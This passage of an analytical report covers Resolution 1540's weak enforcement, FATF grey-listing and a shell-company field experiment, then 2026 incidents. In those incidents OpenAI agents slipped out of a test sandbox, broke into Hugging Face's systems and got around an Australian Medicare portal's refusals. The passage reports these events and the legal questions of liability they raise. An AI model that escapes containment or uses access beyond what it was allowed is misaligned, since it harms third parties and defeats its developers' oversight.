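| Controls on financing such exports | 16 | 8% |
| Controls on transport services | 9 | 5% |

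The figures come from governments' own reports, so they may overstate what existed. Some governments claimed that old export laws or their membership of the weapons treaties already satisfied paragraph 2. The Committee disagreed, because the treaties deal mainly with what states do to one another. Anti-terrorism laws did not fully satisfy it either, because the resolution applies to all unauthorised private actors, not only terrorists.

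In 2006, national laws on chemical weapons were the most promising. Ahlström credits the body that oversees the chemical convention, which had run a programme to help its members pass such laws. A treaty with its own staff and a specific duty to legislate seems to have achieved more in this area than the Security Council's general order.

According to the United Nations, the number of recorded prohibitions under paragraph 2 rose between 2011 and 2016 by 17 per cent for nuclear weapons, 15 per cent for chemical weapons and 13 per cent for biological weapons. Recorded measures of all kinds rose by 7 per cent on average, and by nearly 12 per cent among states that started with low rates. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) still found significant differences between regions, between the three types of weapon, and between criminal prohibitions and export controls.

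By the 2022 review, the overall rate had reached 56 per cent, about 6 per cent higher than in 2016. If that means percentage points, states were gaining roughly one point a year, and at that pace they would fill the last field in the 2060s. A complete matrix may not be a sensible target for every country, since one with no nuclear industry has little to account for. The Committee has resisted this argument, saying that the duty binds every state and that smugglers can use an unregulated territory as a route. The weakest states are also far below the average, and those are the ones a maker or shipper of centrifuge parts would choose.

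### Laws on paper and laws in force

The Stimson Center (2024) points out that the 56 per cent is the share of matrix fields that contain any entry. It does not show whether the measures are thorough or effective. A country could raise its score by passing an export law even if it never hired anyone to review licence applications.

Reviews of the resolution suggest that states have adopted prohibitions faster than they have enforced them. In 2006, 80 states reported export controls but only 69 reported penalties for breaking them. Few states with licensing systems reported enforcing them. Some border agencies had no specific authority over weapons-related goods, and the Committee worried that many states lacked the equipment or technical skill to check cargo. Ten years later, the United Nations again reported solid progress on legal prohibitions and slower progress on enforcement provisions.

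Even passing a law can take years. Malaysia passed one on strategic exports in 2010, about seven years after the discovery of parts that a Malaysian factory had made for Libya. The law gave officials a power to license exports that they had lacked when Khan's network was operating. Its deterrent effect would depend on the inspections, refused licences and prosecutions that followed, and a matrix field that records whether a law exists does not capture those.

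The absence of any nuclear attack by a private group since 2004 is only weak evidence that the resolution works. No private group had used a nuclear weapon before 2004 either, and the materials are hard to obtain whether or not a customs service is doing its job. Suppose that such an attack would happen on average once in 50 years without the resolution and once in 100 years with it. The chance of no attack in 22 years is then about 64 per cent without the resolution and 80 per cent with it, so observing no attack should raise the odds that the resolution works by a factor of only 1.25.

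Resolution 1540 did not stop the Islamic State group from using sulphur mustard in Syria in 2015, when the group controlled territory that the government could not police. The case shows that the resolution depends on a functioning state, though it may still be useful elsewhere. Counts of seizures are also hard to interpret, because a rise can result from more smuggling or better inspections.

### The Security Council as world legislature

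The most serious legal objection is that the Council had no right to make such a law. Before 2001 it had generally used its binding powers against a fairly specific threat, such as a particular country's invasion of its neighbour. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 imposed general, open-ended duties on every state. The legal scholar Stefan Talmon referred to this issue in the title of his 2005 article, *The Security Council as World Legislator*.

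States normally accept new duties by signing and ratifying a treaty. Resolution 1540 instead became binding on 191 states through the votes of the Security Council's fifteen members, after the five permanent members had negotiated the text largely among themselves. India complained that the Council was both defining the rules against proliferation and monitoring compliance, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" Some governments thought the resolution intruded on their parliaments by ordering them to legislate before they could approve or reject the duty.

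Others objected that Resolution 1540 imposes no new duty to disarm, although all five permanent members of the Council have nuclear weapons. The resolution asks states to carry out existing treaties, which combine limits on the spread of weapons with promises of disarmament. At a debate in 2007, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa argued that only eliminating the weapons could remove the danger. A technical objection rests on the UN Charter, which gives the Council only an advisory role in the general regulation of armaments.

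Ahlström bases his reply mainly on the wording of the Charter. Article 39 lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to the peace, and does not say that the threat must come from one place or one event. The Council had already described the spread of these weapons as a threat in 1992. Article 41 lists measures the Council may take short of force, but the list is not exhaustive, and an international tribunal had upheld the Council's creation of general duties in another field. Ahlström concludes that nothing in the Charter makes the resolution plainly unlawful, but leaves open whether such resolutions are effective or legitimate. He also mentions a practical argument for the resolution, that amending the nuclear and biological treaties would probably have taken years of difficult negotiation.

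He then considers whether states' behaviour could settle the matter, since carrying out a resolution of doubtful legality may amount to accepting it. In 2006 about a third of members had not reported, which looked like weak acceptance, although many may have lacked staff. By 2016, 91 per cent had reported, which makes widespread rejection harder to believe. The Council also adopted Resolution 2325 unanimously that year (United Nations 2016). But a government can file a report to avoid trouble while still objecting to the way the duty arose, and a unanimous vote reflects the views of only the fifteen states then on the Council.

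The objection matters in practice even if the lawyers' answer is right. The Council cannot draft a criminal code for Indonesia or train a customs officer in Kenya. It depends on parliaments and ministries to do most of the work, and officials who see the duty as someone else's priority can comply slowly or minimally without openly refusing.

### States that cannot comply, and states that do not

To carry out paragraph 3, a government needs laboratory inspectors, customs officers, licensing staff and prosecutors who understand unusual technology. Ahlström judges that many developing countries could see its requirements as totally unrealistic. The resolution recognises part of the problem and invites richer states to offer help, but that help has been hard to arrange. Security Council Report counted 14 requests and 45 offers in roughly the five years before the 2016 review. Very few of the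 offers responded to a specific request and led to assistance.

A shortage of offers therefore does not explain the failure. According to the Stimson Center, the system appears to give every requirement equal weight and has no structured way to assess risk. A small island state may need to know whether to begin with its port, its hospital's radioactive sources or its criminal code, and the experts cannot simply tell it. A 2020 survey went to the official contacts of 105 states, and 34 replied. Many of those who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role.

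Direct assistance has worked better in some places. *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of the journal *1540 Compass*, includes an account by Sylvain Paile-Calvo, who works on the European Union's export control programme, and the US State Department office that runs the American equivalent. The European programme has helped 53 countries. Together, the two programmes helped Moldova with a new law on strategic trade, and Qatar passed one in 2024. This account comes from the programmes themselves, and it covers new laws but not what those laws prevented. Still, it suggests that sending lawyers and trainers to one country can achieve more than a general appeal from the UN.

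A government that could comply but chooses not to faces little pressure under the resolution, which contains no sanctions for failing to legislate or report. In 2006, when 62 states had still not reported, the Council asked them to do so without delay but set no new deadline. Ahlström observes that the legally binding decisions in that follow-up, Resolution 1673, were addressed to the Committee instead of the states that had ignored the original order. The Council could vote to impose sanctions on a particular offender, but any permanent member could veto them. Later resolutions encouraged work with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and whose methods can put pressure on a country through its banks.

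Some countries that have passed laws against proliferation still do not regulate everyone who assists it. For example, a country may require a factory to hold an export licence but not regulate the person who sets up its shell company. The Stimson Center (2024) cites the argument that lawyers, accountants and other professionals outside the financial sector can arrange deals for North Korea's weapons programmes where no regulation applies to them.

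### What the Committee may do

Council members have argued for years about whether the Committee's experts should evaluate governments' progress or only support states that ask for help. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide, which would have helped define words such as "appropriate" and "effective", but the Committee never produced one.

The arguments became more visible as the mandate neared its end in 2021. The Council briefly extended it in April 2021 and February 2022 while the Committee finished its overdue review (UN Security Council, *Resolution 2663*, 2022). At the February vote, one member said it had supported the extension to preserve consensus but still had "serious concerns" about the text and about how the Committee had worked during the previous year (UN Security Council, 2022, meeting record). In November 2022 the Council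 extended the mandate for ten years.

The Committee has since divided its work among four groups, covering national implementation, assistance, cooperation with other organisations, and outreach, but the old disagreements persisted. When its chair briefed the Council in March 2024, several members acknowledged continuing problems in matching requests for assistance with offers, and efforts to revise the system had stalled. The Stimson Center (2024) thought even modest changes were unlikely, given tensions between major powers.

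Regional coordinators can partly get around the deadlock by helping governments without waiting for the Committee to agree on common standards of performance. A single member can still hold up that agreement. The Committee's mandate runs until November 2032, so the Council can keep the experts at work without settling what they may do.

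## Money-laundering rules: how far international standards reach private firms

Resolution 1540 binds every state but provides few ways to put pressure on a government that ignores it. By contrast, the international standards against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income, have no legal force, but a country that neglects them risks trouble with foreign banks. The standards also set detailed requirements for private firms, and researchers have tested whether firms follow them.

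### A club without a treaty

The G7 governments, the European Commission and eight other countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to deal with profits from the drug trade. It has about forty members, including most of the large economies, but no founding treaty. The website Lawfare describes it as a 65-person body based in Paris. Its forty recommendations set out what national law should contain, such as crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, and proper supervision of banks. Countries outside FATF joined regional bodies modelled on it and promised to follow standards they had no part in writing. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions and observers in its network.

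FATF's recommendations reach private firms through national law. One covers "know your customer" checks, which require a bank to verify who its customer is, understand the purpose of the account and look harder at riskier clients. FATF cannot fine a bank that skips these checks, but the bank's regulator can. In a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse put fines for such failures at close to 2 billion dollars in 2021. Standard Chartered had to pay 1.1 billion dollars for money laundering and sanctions breaches.

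FATF checks governments through mutual evaluation, in which experts from some countries inspect another. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. A team of about five, with at least one specialist each in law, finance and policing, studies the country's system and usually spends about ten working days there. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report and settle its final wording. The report grades the country's laws and how well they work in practice, which counts for more in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025.

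A government with too many failing grades gets time to improve, and if it does too little, FATF names it publicly. The "grey list" contains countries that have promised to fix their systems by an agreed date. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left it in October 2026. The "black list", for the most serious cases, then consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures, such as restrictions on transactions, only against Iran and North Korea.

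Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. According to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), it does not require American banks to apply extra checks to every customer connected to a listed country.

### How banks put pressure on governments

Morse attributes the list's influence to "unofficial market enforcement". Banks know that regulators will punish them for taking on the wrong customers, but the rules leave it unclear which customers are risky. The grey list partly clears this up, and a bank can load it into the software that scores its clients. Payments to and from a listed country then take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks stop dealing with banks there. Those banks lose business and ask their government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also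 pressed for reform.

An earlier article by Morse, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), gives two conditions for this to work. The body that rates countries must be a credible judge of their policies, and the countries must be competing for money from abroad.

National laws have changed quickly. In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 had a strong law against it by 2009, just before FATF began its present listing system, and more than 100 had one about six years later. Almost every listed country adopted a strong law within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Morse estimates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, moved more slowly than some listed countries.

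The obvious weakness of this comparison is that FATF lists countries because their laws are poor, so they have the most room to improve, and a listed government has usually promised to make the kind of change that Morse counts. Even so, the timing is hard to explain without the list. In 2009 none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, while about 20 per cent of the others did, but the listed countries then overtook them. They also moved fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, as we would expect if Morse is right.

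It is much less certain that the laws reduce crime. Terrorist attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a strong law, but Morse does not claim the law is the cause, since a worried government may also be taking many other measures. There is no good measure of the total amount of money laundered.

### What a listing costs

If governments respond to listing because it does economic damage, that damage should appear in financial data. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, tests for it using quarterly figures for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Money also leaves countries for other reasons, such as a rise in American interest rates, so the paper uses a statistical method called double-selection lasso to separate these from the effect of listing. From 2,842 candidate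 variables, the method selects those that best predict capital flows and those that best predict listing, then includes both sets as controls in an ordinary regression.

One study found that listing a country reduced its capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. These are shares of quarterly output, so a country that produces 100 billion dollars a year would lose about 1.9 billion in a quarter. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 4 per cent of GDP. Some of the money seems to have moved into informal channels, but not enough to account for the fall.

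The result is based on few cases, however. Gaps in the data left 81 countries in the sample, 28 of which FATF had listed, and the quarters around a listing made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations. The estimate also depends on the period counted around the announcement, and is 4.8 per cent with one quarter on either side and 8.2 per cent with four.

Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, used similar methods on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found a smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published each listing. Banks could already have learned about a country's weaknesses during its evaluation, so a sudden change on publication suggests that the listing itself caused it. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at that date. Countries that left the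 list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss.

Other evidence is less favourable. Morse estimated in a 2019 article that listing cut lending from foreign banks by about 15 per cent, but missing data left only ten listed countries in the analysis. With 47 listed and 88 never-listed countries, and without the control variables, the estimate shrinks to less than 3 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. A newer method, designed for countries that enter the list at different times, shows no clear effect on bank lending, investment or World Bank aid. Its margin of error for bank lending runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, so it does not rule out Morse's figure.

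Large banks may also rely on the list less than the theory implies, because they screen customers against dozens of lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients from specialist companies. These profiles are much more informative than a list of countries. A listing still seems likely to cause a moderate loss of inflows in small, open economies, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Governments may act without knowing the size, because officials who expect a listing to hurt have reason to pass laws to avoid it. This pressure could weaken if officials learned from experience that a listing did little harm.

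Market pressure is also hard to target. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have one, partly because checking customers there costs more than the business is worth. For a while, Vanuatu and Nauru had no foreign bank willing to serve them. FATF has told banks not to abandon whole countries, but banks decide for themselves where to do business.

Some governments may be unable to meet the standards however strong the pressure. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes FATF's president as saying that 84 per cent of the assessed outcomes in the world's least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness. Even in larger economies, the evaluations may expect too much. Federici's *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* examines reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico and argues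 that they treat domestic constraints as background, although those constraints partly cause the failures.

### Asking for an anonymous company

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested whether private firms follow the standards by asking them to break one. The test involved shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. Zimmerman explains in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that a shell company can sue, hold a bank account and own property. If nobody can trace its owner, it is a good place to hide money. FATF's standards therefore expect firms that set up companies for clients to identify those clients.

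*Global Shell Games*, the team's summary of its results, draws on more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their identity confidential. Chance decided which version of the email a firm received, so differences in the replies could be put down to the wording. The basic version came from a client in a low-risk country. Others added one of the following:

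- a statement that FATF's standards require identification, in some cases with a mention of penalties
- an offer to pay extra for confidentiality
- details that suggested corruption, such as work on government contracts in a country known for bribery
- details that suggested terrorism, such as work for Islamic charities by a client from a country associated with terrorist groups

Forty-eight per cent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identification at all. Mentioning the standards did not make firms more likely to follow them, even when the email referred to penalties, and offering extra money made firms less likely to follow them. Firms were less likely to answer emails that hinted at terrorism and less likely to offer those senders an anonymous company, though some still did.

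Findley, Nielson and Sharman published results from 1,264 firms in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013). In 2017, with Brent Allred as lead author, they reported on 1,639 firms in 176 countries. They found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were significantly less compliant than firms in developing countries or tax havens. They also found that firms in tax havens responded to a mention of international law, which qualifies the earlier finding that such reminders were useless. The 2017 paper is not an independent replication, because its team and method overlap with those of the 2013 paper.

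The tax havens' strong results fit Morse's account. FATF named 23 countries in an earlier round of listing in 2000 and 2001, and small financial centres that depend on foreign business had a great deal to lose from being listed. But the researchers could not assign countries at random, so something else may explain the difference, such as stricter licensing of incorporation firms in the havens.

In the United States, many of the firms that offered anonymous companies broke no law, because no federal statute required them to identify the owners. The US government had helped to write the standard but had not imposed it on the firms, so it failed at the second of the four steps. The 48 per cent figure combines these offers with offers made in countries that did have such a law, where they showed a failure of detection or punishment.

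Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the country in October 2026 and is due to publish it in December.

The experiment measured replies to emails, not completed sales. A firm that asked for no documents in its first reply might have demanded them before registering anything, and a firm that never answered may have been suspicious or just busy. The emails are also more than a decade old, and several countries have since tightened their rules.

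### Market access and AI developers

A similar system for AI might put pressure on governments without a treaty. An international body could inspect how well each country supervises its AI developers and publish a list of the worst. If cloud providers, insurers and investors treated a place on the list as a risk, developers in those countries would pay more for computing power and capital, and might ask their governments for better supervision. Morse sees a wider use for market pressure in the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when about a thousand companies left Russia or cut back further than sanctions required. She also warns that firms may stay away after governments want them to return. Countries that leave the grey list recover only partly, which suggests the same problem.

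Banks pay attention to FATF's list largely because their own regulators can punish them for their dealings with a customer. A cloud provider that faces no penalty for renting computers to a reckless laboratory has much less reason to consult a list, and may want the business. Governments would first have to legally require such providers to check their customers, and then enforce that requirement.

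AI also has no system that every developer must use, whereas most people who move large sums across borders need a bank at some point. The nearest equivalent is advanced chips, which developers must own or have access to in order to train a frontier model. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, without an account that anyone could close. Even in finance, cryptocurrency lets people avoid banks for part of a transfer, and in October 2026 FATF agreed to speed up its work on gaps in how countries regulate it.

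Listing puts most pressure on countries that depend on foreign banks, but the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are much harder to cut off. Many of the investors and cloud companies that would have to react to a listing are American, so if the United States were listed, they would be expected to penalise their own country's industry.

Money-laundering controls also fall far short of the nearly perfect prevention that Bostrom's worst cases would require. If each firm that replied in the shell-company experiment had an independent 22 per cent chance of asking for no identification, a client who collected ten replies would have had about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such firm.

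## OpenAI's agents in other countries' systems: who answers for a company

Resolution 1540 and the standards against money laundering deal mostly with people who hide what they are doing. OpenAI, by contrast, is a company that any government can find. In 2026 its AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems while it was training and testing them. An agent is an AI model that receives a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and chooses its own steps. OpenAI says it did not intend the intrusions. The Australian government was one of the victims and had to work out whom it could hold to account and under what law.

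### The Medicare portal

In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, describes the agent as an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and opened both public and non-public files.

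The direct harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had found no sign of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The government objected strongly to the delay in being told.

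| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
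| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Apparently nobody knew about the intrusion until August. OpenAI found it because a more serious one in July had led it to review billions of earlier runs. It then took at least 29 days to write to the agency, and it used an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

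Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to know more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. In September, Marles had said that the agent's contact with three other government sites looked normal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, by the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government sites.

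### Hugging Face and the other intrusions

The July intrusion hit Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe case of its kind that OpenAI has identified. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were meant to stay in a sandbox, an environment separate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's, as a by-product of trying to solve the tests. An unreleased research model did most of this.

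Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours and downloaded source code. OpenAI had received a warning. By 26 May, models under test had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed. The company later conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

The Medicare intrusion came 24 days after that date. The agent involved had a different task and may have had permission to use the web, so firmer action in May might not have prevented it. But OpenAI already had evidence that its models could break the limits it set for them, which would matter to any court or regulator asking whether it had taken reasonable care.

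Much of the evidence about these events comes from OpenAI, which says it worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its account of the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration. But Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because it could not use the leading American ones.

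Other developers have had similar incidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also names Meta, but the summary is AI-generated and gives little detail. The evidence about Google is also thin. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, says Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

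These disclosures are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a company that reports few intrusions may have caused few or may have searched less thoroughly. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to search about 50 petabytes of records. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases.

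### Inquiries and promised laws

Australia's government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but has not published the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The review also recommends that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

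OpenAI faces no known penalty in Australia for the June intrusion. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a weaker source because it compiles other outlets' reports. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, he did not answer directly.

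In the United States, the main official responses have been inquiries. The OECD mentions one by the state of Alabama. Senator Josh Hawley opened another over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies, but that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

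The FTC could in principle protect foreigners. A 2006 law extended its powers to some practices that harm people abroad, if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. But the commission does not have to act on every foreign government's complaint, and nobody has established that an accidental intrusion by an AI agent counts as an unfair practice.

### When a company's act counts as a state's

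Australia could complain to the United States itself. It would first have to deal with attribution, the set of rules that decide whose conduct counts as a state's. The UN's International Law Commission wrote these rules down in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility, and international courts often rely on them. A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Private conduct normally fails the first part of that test, but there are exceptions:

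- The law of the state gives a private body some governmental authority, as when a company runs a prison.
- Private persons act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a high bar for proving that a state controls a group it supports. The United States had helped to arm, train and finance the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court found that this support broke international law, but it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses, because nobody had proved that Washington had effective control of the operations involved. Washington's links to an AI company with government contracts are usually much looser than its links to the contras were. Nothing public suggests that an American official asked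 OpenAI to research Australian health spending, let alone to break into a portal.

The ICJ's 1980 judgment on the American hostages in Tehran shows how a state can become responsible for private conduct. Militants seized the United States embassy in November 1979. The court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it held that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. It also held that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to continue it. By the same reasoning, a government that learned of an AI company's intrusion and chose to keep the stolen data for its own use might become responsible for what followed.

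States are not automatically liable for what their citizens do abroad. This rule is sensible, because governments would otherwise have to watch their citizens very closely. But it also lets a state collect taxes and gain strategic advantages from an AI company while the victims of the company's accidents have no direct claim against that state. Due diligence partly fills this gap by making the state answer for its own carelessness, though not for the company's act.

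### Due diligence and the Trail smelter

In the 1920s a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, in Canada, sent large amounts of sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into Washington State, about 11 kilometres away, where it damaged crops and trees. The farmers had little hope of winning in court, since Washington's courts could not easily reach a Canadian company and Canadian courts traditionally refused cases about damage to foreign land. The United States therefore took up their claim with Canada.

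Under a convention signed in 1935, Canada agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for damage up to the start of 1932 and to let an arbitral tribunal decide the rest. The tribunal awarded another 78,000 dollars in 1938. In its final decision, in 1941, it held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct. It reasoned that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the harm is "of serious consequence" and the evidence for it is clear and convincing. The tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions according to the weather and the season, and required instruments to record them.

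Lawyers often cite the Trail Smelter case to show that a state must control private sources of harm to its neighbours, but it is a weaker precedent for AI than it may seem. Canada had already agreed to pay and to arbitrate, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Canadian officials had been careless. Both governments knew where the smoke came from, and instruments could measure it. Australia's own ministers called the Medicare breach minor, so it is hard to call it a case of serious consequence.

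Later decisions made the duty more specific. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn approaching ships, though it did not decide who had laid them. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the same court said that due diligence requires a state to have rules for private operators and to enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance". A tribunal on the law of the sea added in 2011 that the standard can rise as knowledge improves and as an activity becomes riskier.

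Applied to AI, these decisions would make a later intrusion easier to blame on the United States than the first one. In June, American officials could say they had no reason to expect an agent doing research to break into a foreign portal. After OpenAI's disclosures, that excuse would be weaker if the government still required no precautions. Australia would still have to show what American officials knew and when, and OpenAI may have told them as little as it told the Australian government.

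States also disagree about how far due diligence applies to computer networks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. Britain, among others, has said that it does not yet see enough state practice for a binding rule. The norm's wording is also hard to apply to a case like this one, because a company's accident is not, by itself, an internationally wrongful act. Only states and some other international bodies commit those.

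Even a strong claim might never reach a judge. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, so Australia would need American consent or a treaty that refers the dispute to the court. The Trail arbitration also took place only because Canada agreed to it.

### How space law treats companies

Governments have accepted more responsibility for what companies do in space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. It also requires the appropriate state to authorise a company's activities and supervise them continuously. The article was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted room for business. Under a 1972 convention,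 a state that launches an object into space must also pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, and the victim does not have to prove negligence.

The case of Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, shows how a government can enforce its side of this arrangement. In 2017 Swarm asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, to approve four satellites, each 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick. The FCC refused in December because it doubted that anyone could track such small objects reliably enough to avoid collisions with other spacecraft. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. The FCC withdrew its approval for a later Swarm launch and investigated. In December 2018 the company agreed to pay 900,000 dollars and follow a plan to prevent further breaches.

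All four steps worked in this case, although detection came late. The treaty bound the United States, American law required a licence, the FCC found out about the launch, and Swarm paid a penalty. But nobody stopped the satellites on their way from California to the launch pad, and the penalty could not undo the launch. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly doubted that the sum would deter others and put more faith in the bad publicity. The FCC also had strong leverage over Swarm, which needed further licences to operate.

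Under an equivalent of Article VI for AI, Australia would not have to prove that American officials had directed the agent, and the United States would have to supervise OpenAI before anything went wrong. Supervision would be much harder than in space because launches are rare and visible, while OpenAI had to review billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. A regulator could not approve each run in advance, so it would have to license a company's methods of testing and monitoring.

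Governments would probably resist such a treaty as well. In 1967 few companies had any business in space, so governments risked little by promising to answer for them. The United States would now have to accept responsibility for some of its most valuable firms, and for accidents that nobody can yet predict well.

### The Medicare breach in four steps

No treaty obliges the United States to stop American companies' agents from breaking into foreign computers. The closest is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which both countries have joined. Its members must make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without right. They must also be able to hold a company liable if poor supervision by its managers lets someone under its authority commit such a crime for its benefit. But that provision is written for human offenders, so it does not clearly cover an intrusion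 that no employee planned.

Australia's Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data, including conduct abroad that has its result in Australia. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) explains that these offences fit AI agents poorly because prosecutors must prove intent and knowledge. People who want a prosecution can answer that OpenAI gave the agent its task and tools. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, argues similarly in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a person gives it. Still, asking an agent to study health spending is not the same as intending it to break into a portal. A prosecutor's best route might be the Code's provision that lets a court find a company at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated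 an offence.

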